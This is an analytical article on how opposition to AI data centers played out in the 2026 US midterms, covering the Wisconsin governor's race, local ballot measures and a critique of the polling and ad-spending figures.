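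### "Data Center David Crowley"

Tiffany, a congressman from northern Wisconsin and an ally of Trump, began the year in favor of data centers. In January he described them as "exciting new technology" and voted in Congress for legislation meant to get them built faster. A few months later he was promising to repeal the state's tax breaks for them (Baram, 2026, *Wisconsin GOP Candidate Is Exploiting the Data Center Backlash*). He made the promise on April 4, in response to a video about the tax breaks and a proposed 14% rise in electricity rates (Beecher Local, 2026, *Tiffany vows to end subsidies for data centers in Wisconsin*). Gallup published its 71% figure more than five weeks later, so the figure cannot explain his change of position.

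Within a week of the primary, Tiffany was airing a television ad about "Data Center David Crowley." It used Crowley's remark at a November 2025 forum that Wisconsin had an opportunity to become an AI and data center hub for the whole world. *Data Centers a Hot Issue As Governor's Race Takes Off* (Spears, 2026) reports the ad's other claims: Crowley "won't roll back tax incentives", lakes would run dry, family farms would be paved over, and "the people building" data centers were paying for his campaign.

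The claim about money was true only in a narrow sense. The donors were unions whose members build data centers, but the ad closed with "Big Tech wins. Wisconsin pays," so many viewers would have thought of Microsoft or OpenAI. Tiffany had himself recently taken $5,000 from a lobbyist for the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition. The claim about tax incentives was more accurate. Crowley had told the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel in July that the state should review the incentives rigorously but not end them all automatically. The ad left out that a Republican legislature had passed the main incentive in the 2023–25 state budget.

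On August 20 Tiffany began a "Protect Our Farmland Tour." His press release, which ran as Urban Milwaukee's *Data Center David Crowley’s Plan Would Destroy at Least 100,000 Acres*, compared that area to nearly two-thirds of the land in Wisconsin's state parks. Farmland was a convenient theme for a Republican who had opposed solar and wind projects for years, because Crowley wanted data centers to bring their own clean energy. It also helped Tiffany play down his disagreement with Trump, who was urging towns to accept data centers. Tiffany told voters that Trump opposed the loss of farmland too.

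Crowley made the same accusation against Tiffany. In a press release on Urban Milwaukee, he declared that Tiffany "loves data centers" and had cast the deciding vote in Congress for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The House passed the bill containing that ban by one vote, so any member who supported it could be said to have cast the deciding vote. The Senate later removed the ban, as Common Dreams noted. The Democratic Governors Association's *New Protect Our Wisconsin Ad Highlights Congressman Tom Tiffany’s Record* describes another ad, which blamed Tiffany for a $68 billion tax break for data centers in Trump's budget law. This was apparently the same tax break that Annie Andrews used against Darline Graham in South Carolina, but Tiffany, unlike Graham, was in Congress when it passed.

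Other ads for Crowley hardly mentioned Tiffany's record. One group spent $634,795 in August on an ad promising that Crowley would stop AI data centers from making energy bills "skyrocket", according to MPR News. Each side's ads said its own candidate opposed data centers and accused the other candidate of favoring them.

### How Crowley changed his position

By mid-August, both nominees wanted to protect electricity customers, give communities the final say over projects and ban nondisclosure agreements between developers and local governments. Neither supported a moratorium. They differed most clearly on the sales tax exemption, which covers construction materials, equipment and electricity.

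| | Tiffany | Crowley in mid-August | Crowley by October 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax exemption | Repeal it | Review it | Repeal it |
| Moratorium | Opposed | Opposed | Pause new projects during a state review |
| Local communities | Final say | Final say | Final say |

The first difference ended on October 14, when Crowley said at a forum that he would "absolutely" sign a repeal of the exemption, which Republican legislators had proposed the week before. Focal News' *Crowley backs ending Wisconsin’s data center sales-tax exemption* (2026) cites an estimate by the legislature's nonpartisan budget office that the exemption could cost about $1.5 billion at first and $369 million a year after that. At that rate the total would exceed $2 billion in the second year, which fits the figure Tiffany was using. Property taxes and the taxes that construction companies and their workers pay might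 offset some of the loss.

This may have been less of a reversal than it looked. Semafor reported that at a debate in late July, all of Hong's rivals had promised to stop tax incentives for data centers. If that report is right, Crowley returned to his more cautious position after winning the nomination, then abandoned it again.

Crowley changed his mind on the moratorium after the state settled a lawsuit over data center permits. The Sierra Club had sued the state's Department of Natural Resources in July for issuing permits for the OpenAI data center in Port Washington without a full environmental study. In the October 16 settlement, the department agreed to study the effects of data centers across the state but did not agree to stop issuing permits in the meantime, according to The Daily News' *Wisconsin DNR to study data centers’ environmental costs* (2026). Four days later, as early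 voting opened in Madison, Crowley said that "there should be a pause" during the study.

His campaign added that he would work with the legislature to halt new projects until the study was complete. The department has until January 2028 to finish it, according to Focal News' *Wisconsin data center review prompts Crowley to urge temporary halt to projects* (2026). Since the new governor takes office in January 2027, a pause could last about a year, the same length as the one Hong had proposed. Tiffany promised only that the department would hold projects to strict environmental standards before issuing permits.

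Crowley defeated Tiffany on November 3 and became the first Black governor elected in Wisconsin. Ross (2026) reported that night in *Crowley beats Tiffany to become first Black governor in Wisconsin history* that Crowley led 54.8% to 45.2% with about 65% of the vote counted, although his opponents had vastly outspent him.

Two days later Crowley said that as governor he was considering requiring developers to disclose more about their water and energy use and to show community support before a project could proceed, ABC News reported. He also wanted to shield ratepayers and taxpayers from the projects' energy costs. The examples ABC reported did not include a pause, although he had not withdrawn the idea. Democrats won full control of the state government, so he will not need Republican votes to enact a pause.

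### Why the attack lost its force

For Tiffany's attack to win votes, people had to care about data centers and believe that he would restrict them more than Crowley would. It was already doubtful that they cared enough, since 5% called data centers their top issue. After October 20, it was also hard to believe that Tiffany would be stricter. A voter who wanted to end the tax exemption could pick either candidate, and one who wanted a pause had a reason to pick Crowley.

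Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette poll, told NOTUS in August that the campaign would probably make people care more about data centers, but that there would not be "a sharp contrast" between the candidates if both called for regulation. Without that contrast, the added attention would not help either candidate.

The candidates could still argue about who was sincere, but neither had a strong case. *Have David Crowley and Tom Tiffany both expressed support for data centers?* (Kertscher, 2026) confirmed in October that both had. Kelly Gallaher, chair of the Racine County Democratic Party, said she "flat-out" didn't believe Tiffany's promises, and plenty of Republicans presumably felt the same about Crowley's. When both records are mixed, most people will probably believe their own party's candidate.

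Gallup's results help explain both the appeal of Tiffany's strategy and its limits. Nationally, 63% of Republicans opposed a data center in their area, so he could attack the industry without offending most of his own supporters. But fewer Republicans than Democrats were strongly opposed, so the strongest opponents were disproportionately people who disagreed with Tiffany about nearly everything else. He had a better chance of discouraging Hong's supporters from voting than of winning their votes, but Crowley's call for a pause gave them a reason to turn out.

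Crowley led by 9.6 points in the partial count. To erase that lead, Tiffany would have needed about one voter in 20 to switch from Crowley to him. That is roughly the share who named data centers as their top issue in July, and some of them already supported Tiffany. The attack could have decided a closer race, but Crowley would probably have won this one even if he had kept his August positions.

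ABC News attributed Crowley's harder line to pressure from Tiffany, and the dates of his two shifts fit that explanation, although Hong's near victory had also shown Crowley how many Democrats would vote for a candidate who wanted a moratorium. Tiffany, a Republican, opposed a pause on data centers and lost, but his pressure may be part of the reason Wisconsin gets one.

### Other candidates who ran against data centers

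In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed sought the Democratic nomination for the Senate. On January 8, two days after Hong announced her plan, he published "terms of engagement" for AI that set conditions on hiring and energy use but did not include a pause. His position had hardened by the end of July, when he rallied outside a data center that OpenAI and Oracle were building in Saline Township and said that officials could not approve any more until there were federal "guardrails."

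El-Sayed narrowly won the primary on August 4. His main opponent, Representative Haley Stevens, had talked about protecting residents from higher costs but not about limiting construction, so voters had a clearer choice on data centers than Wisconsin's did in November. NPR reported his win alongside the Gallup figure, but he had called for a halt only days before the vote, too late to explain most of his support. He also won the general election, in which Democrats kept all their Senate seats.

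Chuck Gray went further than either nominee in Wisconsin. He won the August 18 Republican primary for Wyoming's only House seat after running ads that promised to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban, according to Axios. That put him close to Bernie Sanders on the issue and directly against Trump. Wyoming had not elected a Democrat to the House since 1976, so the primary was his main obstacle. Primary voters cannot choose between candidates by party, so a single issue can matter more, but Gray's win alone is not proof that data centers mattered in this race.

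In Georgia's Republican contest for governor, six ads also attacked Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones over data centers. An outside group used the subject to accuse him of corruption. Jones lost the June runoff to Rick Jackson, a healthcare billionaire, who lost in November. It is hard to tell how much Republican voters cared about the data centers and how much they cared about the alleged corruption.

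Pennsylvania's race for governor resembled Wisconsin's. The Republican challenger, Stacy Garrity, accused Governor Josh Shapiro of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. Shapiro imposed new restrictions in August and was reelected. In Florida, the Republican Byron Donalds kept the governorship for his party. His allies had spent more than $2.5 million on an ad promising protection from data centers that raise utility rates. In Ohio, Vivek Ramaswamy said data centers were voters' biggest worry after property taxes, but he lost to Amy Acton, who had proposed a halt before he did.

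## Local ballot measures on data centers

Wisconsin's voters chose between two candidates who both promised to restrict data centers. On the same day, people in dozens of towns, cities and counties could vote on data centers directly. These votes come closest to the question Gallup asked, because people were deciding about their own area. Lundry counted 47 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted to block, pause or limit data centers won 46. It received about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes, close to the 71% of adults who told Gallup in March that they were opposed.

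### Why the published counts differ

Other outlets reported that supporters of restrictions had won 44 of 47 measures, 40 of 41, or 39 of 41. The totals differ because the outlets counted at different times and included different measures.

The libertarian magazine Reason published the earliest count the afternoon after the election, reporting that the side favoring restrictions had won "all but two" contests. It did not name the two exceptions. One must have been Harwood, North Dakota, that side's only loss in later counts. The other was probably a contest with incomplete results.

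Two days later, Bonatesta (2026) reported 40 wins out of 41 measures in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Lundry counted six more measures, at least three of them in Maine, where he found seven moratoriums and Bonatesta found three. Maine's secretary of state does not report the results of local questions, so anyone counting them has to check town by town.

The 44-of-47 figure comes from Lundry's own tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026) cites the tracker for 44 wins, one loss and two contests still being counted. Lundry evidently included those two among his 46 wins because the restrict side was ahead. All these totals are based on unofficial returns.

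Slade and colleagues gave two conflicting counts in the same article, "all but one" and 44 of 47. They also wrote that 77% of 265,967 voters had chosen restrictions. The actual share was 73%, a difference of more than 10,000 votes. The 77% figure is Lundry's median across the measures, which gives a village the same weight as a city. Only seven of the 47 measures were moratoriums, but Slade and colleagues called them all moratoriums.

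### Wilmington overturned its council four times

In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned four parcels totaling about 546 acres from rural residential to light industrial for a proposed $6 billion data center. Residents and planning officials had objected, according to WCPO's *Wilmington city council approves zoning changes near proposed Amazon data center site*. A resident told WHIO (2026) that opponents would start a referendum as soon as they could get the ordinance certified.

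The petitioners needed 1,122 valid signatures, or 35% of the number of people who voted in the last election for governor. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that they filed 1,529 in March. That total is nearly half the number of people who voted in that election, though some of the signatures may have been invalid.

The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but the four rezonings stayed on the ballot. If voters had upheld them, another developer could have used the land. About 80% of voters chose to overturn each rezoning. Because the same people answered four nearly identical questions, Wilmington is effectively one result. Counting it once would change the national total from 46 of 47 to 43 of 44.

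### Harwood rejected a review process

Harwood's residents, who number fewer than 1,000, learned in August 2025 that the developer Applied Digital planned a huge data center there, and the city council approved it the next month. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the mayor, Blake Hankey, had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company in July. Some residents formed a group, Voices of Harwood, and drafted an amendment to the city's charter.

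The amendment would have required an independent professional review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large industrial project. Voters rejected it 325 to 105.

Several headlines overstated the Harwood result by describing it as a vote in favor of data centers. Greenwood (2026) acknowledges in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the amendment would not have affected the data center already under construction. The amendment also covered other industries. Hankey argued that its requirements would have been a financial burden for such a small city, and someone who wanted no more data centers there could have agreed with him.

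A coalition that included the regional chamber of commerce also paid for mailers against the amendment, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Michael Swartz of Voices of Harwood complained that a rewritten ballot summary made the proposal sound more burdensome, and said he would probably have voted no if he had read only the summary. But the summary and mailers changed the result only if about a third of the no voters would otherwise have supported the measure.

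### When "no" meant restricting data centers

In 13 of the 47 measures, a yes vote would have allowed or endorsed a data center, so supporters of restrictions wanted people to vote no. Joliet, Illinois, asked voters whether the city council should approve data centers for AI. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that nearly 80% voted no. In four Illinois townships near St. Louis, between 74% and 83% voted no on similar questions. The Harwood measure was itself a restriction, so a no vote there was a vote against restricting data centers. Whether a measure passed or failed therefore doesn't alone show what voters thought of data centers.

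Of the 34 restrictions that needed a yes vote, 33 passed. This helps rule out the explanation that the landslides in Joliet and Wilmington came from unsure voters, who often vote no on ballot measures to keep things as they are. That habit should have hurt the restrictions that needed a yes vote.

Lundry also found that the restrict side averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that did not. He concluded that the words mattered.

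His own breakdown by type of measure suggests otherwise. Five of the nine were rules about procedure, such as Harwood's, and averaged 51%. For all nine to average 64%, the other four must have averaged about 80%, higher than the measures that named data centers. Those four were probably Wilmington's rezonings, where voters would already have known what the land was for. The low average for the nine therefore seems to come from the procedural rules rather than from the failure to name data centers. Each town voted on only one version of its question, so the results cannot show whether naming data centers changed the vote.

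### Support by type of measure

| Type of measure | Number | Average for the restrict side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether people want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Process rules | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, requires developers of very large data centers to post a bond if they want certain tax breaks. It passed with 87% of the vote.

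Lundry's explanation is that people vote against a data center they can picture but are less sure about a procedural measure. Two of the closest results fit this. Grove City, Ohio, passed a rule requiring a public vote on very large developments with 55% of the vote. Sprigg Township, Ohio, adopted zoning with 53% of 627 votes, the narrowest margin of the night, even though without zoning the township would have had no influence over a data center proposed for a former power plant site.

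Process rules also affect people who have nothing to do with data centers. Zoning can limit what any landowner in a township may build, and some people in Sprigg Township may have opposed zoning for that reason. But a process rule can evidently win easily in a town already arguing about a data center. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where OpenAI was planning its data center, approved a rule requiring a public vote on large tax districts.

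Size limits averaged 7 points less than blanket bans, probably because different towns voted on the two types rather than because voters preferred bans. In any one town, a size limit should do at least as well as a blanket ban, because most people who would ban every data center would presumably rather ban the large ones than have no limit.

Some types of measure were also concentrated in a few places. All seven moratoriums were in Maine, so the 74% there may have more to do with the state than with the type of measure. Four of the six votes on specific projects were in Wilmington, and most of the advisory votes were in Illinois.

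Each group has so few measures that one result can also change its average considerably. Without Harwood, process rules average 57%. The grouping itself is uncertain. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio towns that approved outright bans, while Bonatesta counts three in Ohio and Lundry counts only four in the whole country. Process rules clearly did worse than the other five types, but the differences among those five may mean little.

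### Why the match with Gallup's 71% is weak evidence

Among Gallup's respondents who gave an opinion, 72% opposed data centers, one point below the average 73% vote for restrictions in the local ballot measures. This similarity doesn't show that the elections confirmed the poll, because the poll and the votes measured different things in different populations. The match also depends on which average is used, since the median vote for restrictions was 77%.

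Gallup chose its respondents at random from the whole country, while the November votes were held largely in places that had decided to hold one, often because residents were angry enough about a project to collect signatures. A town is not typical if its petition has almost half as many signatures as the last election had voters. Only about one in a thousand American adults cast the roughly 260,000 votes, and nearly half of the measures were in Ohio.

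Self-selection probably made the restrict side's share higher than it would have been in a national vote, but it can also lower that share, because officials who give in early can leave residents with nothing to vote on. In Mason, Michigan, opponents petitioned against an ordinance regulating data centers because they thought it too weak, and the council repealed it instead of putting it to a vote. According to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026), that state had reached that number before the election.

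Midterm voters also don't represent all adults, though that probably matters less. Campaigns may matter more, because Gallup's respondents answered without first hearing from either side. In Harwood, voters heard from the mayor and the chamber of commerce. Angela Huffman, an organizer near Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told the Ohio Capital Journal that people were already concerned, so her group only had to reach them in time to get their signatures.

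Many of the measures were also about something other than whether people wanted a data center. A voter might welcome one and still support Perry's bond, or oppose one and still vote against zoning. The ten advisory votes were the most like Gallup's question. In those, the restrict side averaged 81%, 10 points above Gallup's figure, which is roughly what one would expect in places with a live dispute. The overall 73% may be close to Gallup's figure only because self-selection raised it and the process rules and size limits lowered it.

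The votes are still useful evidence that people meant what they had been telling pollsters. The side favoring restrictions won 83% in Alhambra, California, a city of 80,000, with some ballots still to count, and 88% in Morgan County, Illinois, where more than 10,000 people voted. Voters had months of news coverage to consider, and many were making binding decisions. However, a ballot question cannot measure how much the issue matters to voters, because someone who had never thought about data centers before reading the ballot counted the same as someone who had spent the year fighting one.

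### What the measures can stop

Nine of the measures on Bonatesta's list were nonbinding, including all seven in Illinois. A council can still approve a data center after a nonbinding vote, but its members will know what most voters thought of the idea.

Many of the Ohio measures are legally binding. Nine communities there passed limits modeled on the volunteer group Conserve Ohio's proposed state ban on data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. A 25-megawatt limit allows a small data center but excludes the kind that people were protesting against, such as the two buildings in Harwood, which will draw 280 megawatts.

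Trenton, in southwestern Ohio, was one of the nine. *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026) reports that the city's new limit stops it from annexing 600 acres for an Amazon project and puts in doubt a second data center that the property company Prologis is already building. The city council had declined to put the measure on the ballot, but the Ohio Supreme Court ordered a vote. Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* reports that the petition had 336 valid signatures, about 4% of Trenton's registered voters.

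The effect in Ashville, south of Columbus, is less certain. In April the village council approved terms with the developer EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant. It declared the resolution an emergency, which under Ohio law prevents a referendum. The state supreme court unanimously found the village's reasons for the declaration insufficient, according to WYSU's *Ohio Supreme Court rules on potential vote on two data centers* (2026). About 80% of voters then rejected the terms.

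Most of those terms were not legally binding, however; only four provisions were, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections*. Voters mainly removed the basis for the village's negotiations with the company. EdgeConneX also planned to seek permission for the gas plant from a state board, which the village's voters do not control.

Other measures delay projects or add conditions. At least three of Maine's moratoriums last only six months. Grove City's rule leads to another vote whenever a developer wants to use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A city's ban applies only within city limits, so a developer can look for land in the next township.

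### What has followed

Smartland Energy had proposed a gas plant in Upper Sandusky to power a data center next door. Nearly 77% of voters approved a ban in a binding vote, and two days later the company wrote that it respected the outcome and would take time to reflect. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centers by two to one and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a Meta data center the year before.

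The day after the election, the industry group Infrastructure for America released a "good actor pledge" in which its members promised to be open with communities and not to strain local power and water supplies. *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (Pirani, 2026) reports that by the end of November the industry was promising to earn local trust in Ohio.

Conserve Ohio wants the legislature to pass a 12-month moratorium before the end of the year. November's record turnout raised the number of signatures the group needs to get its own proposal on the 2027 ballot, because Ohio sets that number as a share of the votes cast for governor (Kasler, 2026, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*). The group had needed 413,487 signatures to qualify for the 2026 ballot.

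Two more towns vote in December. Clarksville, Arkansas, will decide whether to authorize bonds for two data center projects. Mandan, North Dakota, will decide on December 15 whether to ban large data centers, after more than 700 residents signed a petition. Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026) reports that Stark Power has proposed a $3.4 billion project there. Unlike Harwood's amendment, Mandan's measure is a ban, so it will be a better test of whether North Dakotans are unusually friendly to data centers.

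## Whether opposition to data centers changed votes

Voters could reject a data center in a local measure without giving up anything else they wanted, but choosing a member of Congress on the same ballot was harder because that choice also affected taxes, prices and the war in Iran. Writers soon disagreed about how much data centers had mattered in the races for Congress and governor. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger over data centers contributed to the Democrats' victories. Reason ran the headline "It Was a Data Center Election After All." Lundry, who had tracked the local measures, called the midterms an affordability election, with data centers as the part voters could see.

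None of them doubted that most voters opposed data centers. But even people who cared a lot about the issue may not have changed their vote, because many would have voted for the Democrat anyway.

### Opposition among people who voted

The exit polls clearly show that most voters opposed local data centers. Lundry reports that NBC News and CBS News both found 76% of voters opposed to a data center in their community. These matching figures may come from the same interviews, because the networks have pooled their exit polling in past elections. The AP Voter Poll found about three-quarters of voters opposed, with majorities in red and blue states. It surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

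Voters were apparently at least as opposed as the adults Gallup had surveyed in March. CBS found opposition among 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), by four survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts, reports a similar gap between the parties among 1,000 adults surveyed in August.

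| Opposed to a local data center | Gallup, March | University of Massachusetts, August | CBS exit poll, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone surveyed | 71% | 65% | 76% |
| Democrats | 75% | 76% | 87% |
| Independents | 74% | 67% | 78% |
| Republicans | 63% | 52% | 62% |

The gap in opposition between Democrats and Republicans was 12 points in Gallup's survey and about 25 in the other two. The pollsters used different methods, so the parties may not have moved apart. But any gap this wide makes opposition correlate with how people vote, even if nobody votes because of the issue.

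CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) concludes that the opposition "benefited Democratic candidates", since most opponents had voted for them. But most opponents could have voted Democratic even if the issue changed no votes, because Democrats were more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers. Suppose the electorate was 36% Democrats, 30% independents and 34% Republicans, that all Democrats and Republicans voted for their own party, and that independents split evenly regardless of their views on data centers. With CBS's levels of opposition in each group, 57% of opponents would still have voted Democratic, compared with 33% of everyone else.

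CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a data center nearby and that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party. The evidence of an effect would be stronger if Republicans who opposed data centers had deserted the party more often than other Republicans did. Even that would not prove that the issue changed votes, because Republicans who had lost patience with Trump over prices might also have become more willing to oppose the data centers he was promoting.

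The Massachusetts researchers suggest that the Democratic sweep and the rejection of data centers are related, and that Republicans' ties to the AI industry "may have contributed" to their losses, though the headline omits the "may." Their survey shows that data centers were unpopular in August, but it did not follow respondents to November to see whether any changed their vote.

### How much the issue mattered to voters

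In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major one, for a total of 56%. The AP Voter Poll found that about a quarter of voters considered AI data centers crucial. NBC's poll did not require voters to rank the issues, so they could call every issue a major factor, and many came close to doing so. Reason, however, described the NBC result as a majority calling data centers "a top issue".

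In NBC's poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major issue, compared with 73% for immigration enforcement, 74% for the war in Iran, 89% for the cost of living and 90% for government corruption. The average voter called nearly four of these five issues crucial or major.

When pollsters asked people to pick a single issue, few chose data centers. In an October NBC poll, 3% said AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country. The polling firm TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters nationally on October 29, and 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th of 15 issues.

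The lowest figure comes from the Republican polling firm Cygnal. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). That figure may leave out some voters who objected to a data center's noise or water use but didn't think of that as an AI issue.

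| Survey | What voters said about data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | A crucial or major factor, with AI | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | Crucial | About 25% |
| NBC exit poll | Crucial, with AI | 23% |
| NBC, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| TrueDot, October 29 | Most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote (AI) | 1% |

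These results are compatible, since a voter can call four issues crucial but can name only one as the most important. The low figures better indicate how many people might have chosen a candidate because of data centers alone. State polls earlier in the year had found somewhat higher figures, 5% in Wisconsin and 8% in Texas.

Reason argued that the 3% was a sign of strength, because practically nobody would have named data centers in 2024. It also said that voters' main concern about data centers was electricity prices, so some people who named the cost of living must have had data centers in mind. TrueDot's results fit the claim about electricity prices. Higher electricity bills were the main worry about data centers for 23%, ahead of harms from AI and strain on the grid (15% each) and water use (13%).

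The overlap is probably real but limited. Lundry notes that inflation has been the top issue in YouGov's polls since 2022, well before most people had an opinion about data centers, so most of the worry about prices has other causes. CBS News (2026) reports that voters whose finances had worsened over two years backed Democrats for the House, as did those who called the economy bad. That evidence has the same weakness as the evidence about data centers, because Democrats are more likely to call the economy bad when a Republican is president. Worry about prices is still more likely than opposition to data centers to be the main cause, since far more voters ranked prices first.

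People can also want the government to act on an issue that did not decide their vote. Mills reports that when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. TrueDot asked what Washington should prioritize in 2027, and 10% chose data centers, while 38% chose the economy and 27% chose grocery costs.

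### The TrueDot experiment

In its survey, TrueDot also tested how much question wording affects people's answers about their own votes. It randomly split its sample in half and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote; 57% answered "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether candidates' positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Lundry reports that 33% of that entire half said data centers had influenced their vote.

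With about 976 people in each half, the margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43/976 + 0.33 × 0.67/976), or roughly 4 points. Weighting would make it somewhat larger. The 24-point difference far exceeds that, and because people were randomly assigned to each version, the wording must have caused nearly all of the gap.

Asking "how much" implies that there was some influence. A person who had barely thought about data centers could choose "some" to be agreeable, or to avoid seeming ignorant about an issue in the news. The yes-or-no version made it easy to say that the issue hadn't mattered. But it can undercount influence, because a person with a slight preference may say no, and people who take many surveys learn that answering yes leads to more questions. The true share who felt some influence may lie between 33% and 57%, but it could also be below 33% if people overestimate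 how much they think about policy.

NBC's exit poll also asked voters to rate the importance of data centers without first asking whether the issue had mattered at all, so its 56% is probably too high as well. If a yes-or-no question lowered it in the same proportion, it would fall to about 32%. This estimate is rough because "crucial" and "major" are stronger words than "a lot" and "some."

In TrueDot's survey, only 23% cited data centers themselves as something that affected their vote, fewer than the 28% who cited politicians not listening. People angry about a secret deal with a developer may have been voting against officials' conduct more than against the data center.

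OpenAI, which was planning data centers, paid for the survey and would benefit if politicians believed that voters did not care about the issue. A sponsor can influence which questions a pollster asks and which results it releases, but random assignment protects the comparison between the two halves. The finding that 3% called data centers their top issue also matches NBC's poll, and neither Lundry nor Reason reports that OpenAI paid for that poll.

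The 57% and 33% figures don't measure how many people changed their vote. A lifelong Democrat who liked Sherrod Brown's attacks on data centers could truthfully say the issue had influenced her a lot. Some people may also have supported a candidate because he welcomed data centers. And TrueDot interviewed registered voters five days before the election, when some had not yet voted and some would not vote at all.

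TrueDot's published results therefore don't indicate how much opposition to data centers changed the vote, if at all. If one in ten of the 33% had switched from the Republican to the Democrat and nobody had switched the other way, the national margin would have moved by twice 3.3, or 6.6 points, enough to flip many seats. If only one in a hundred had switched, the margin would have moved by 0.7 points.

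### What the campaigns spent

Democrats paid for most of the $380 million or more in television ads that mentioned data centers. They outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Climate Power, a clean energy advocacy group, gave a lower total of $311 million in a November 23 memo, attributing $234 million to Democrats and $71 million to Republicans, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026).

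| Total | Who published it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than $380 million | Associated Press, November 6 | Television ads mentioning data centers, by campaigns "large and small" |
| $311 million | Climate Power, November 23 | Ads mentioning AI data centers in 137 races |
| $140 million | Newsweek, November 4 | Ads against data centers by Democratic campaigns and their allies |
| More than $45 million | NPR, before the election | Ads in races for governor, House and Senate, January to August |

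NPR's total is the easiest to reconcile with AP's because both used data from the tracking firm AdImpact. NPR stopped counting in August and left out races for lower offices. The totals differ by about $335 million, so most of the advertising ran in the last two months, unless campaigns for lower offices spent an implausible amount.

Newsweek counted only Democratic spending. If Democrats outspent Republicans three to one and almost nobody else advertised, Democrats spent about $285 million of AP's total, twice Newsweek's figure. Newsweek may have used older data or excluded ads that mentioned data centers only in passing, but these are guesses because it gave neither a source nor a closing date. Climate Power also used AdImpact's data, and its total is probably lower than AP's because it covered fewer races.

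All of these totals probably overstate what campaigns spent on the issue itself. For example, an ad for David Crowley in Wisconsin promised lower costs and affordable housing before mentioning data centers, and NPR reported the full price of airing it.

The Democrats' advertising advantage came late in the campaign. Through August, slightly more of this advertising supported Republican candidates than Democratic ones, $22 million to $21 million, according to an NPR analysis carried by MPR News. More than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where much of it paid for Republicans' attacks on another Republican. Subtracting the August figures from Climate Power's totals leaves about $213 million for Democrats and $49 million for Republicans in the final two months, a ratio of more than four to one.

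By then the Democrats already led the generic ballot by more than 6 points, according to RealClearPolitics' *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*. Generic ballot polls ask people which party's candidate they would support for the House. Most of the ads about data centers ran later, so they cannot have created the lead, though they may have widened it or kept it from shrinking. News coverage and local protests could have contributed earlier.

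### Newsweek's count of defeated "boosters"

Newsweek rated members of Congress from 1 for an AI skeptic to 5 for a booster, and concluded that those with the records most in favor of AI were the most likely to lose. This looks like direct evidence that voters punished supporters of the industry.

Newsweek wrote that two of five defeated Republican Senate incumbents, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. It seems to have reached 60% by adding Darline Graham, whom it described as a recipient of AI money and not as a booster. One of the two boosters it named, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for an open seat, not an incumbent senator.

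The House figure is correct, since 13 of 15 is 87%, but Newsweek did not report the share of boosters among all House Republicans. If that share was 80%, a group of 15 randomly chosen House Republicans would include at least 13 boosters about 40% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time if the share was 50%.

Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, so boosters were probably common among Republicans. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* sorted 256 members by their attitude to AI and also found a striking difference between the parties, though its author called the method "inherently subjective." In a bad year for Republicans, the defeated members will include many boosters because so many of them will be Republicans, just as they will include many opponents of higher taxes.

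Comparing all defeated Republicans with all survivors would still be unfair, because most survivors had safe seats. It would be better to compare Republicans in districts that Trump had carried by similar margins and see whether the boosters lost more often than the skeptics. Newsweek's count of 15 defeated incumbents was also early. Democrats eventually took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, so a full list would probably be much longer.

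Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, argues for an effect based on a single district, New Jersey's 2nd, where a Democrat won unexpectedly. Studying one district closely can show what voters there were angry about, which a national tally cannot. But a wave election produces surprise winners in many districts, and some of those districts will have a disputed data center by coincidence. The analysis would also need to examine districts with disputes where the Republican held on.

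### Did the issue disappoint the Democrats who used it?

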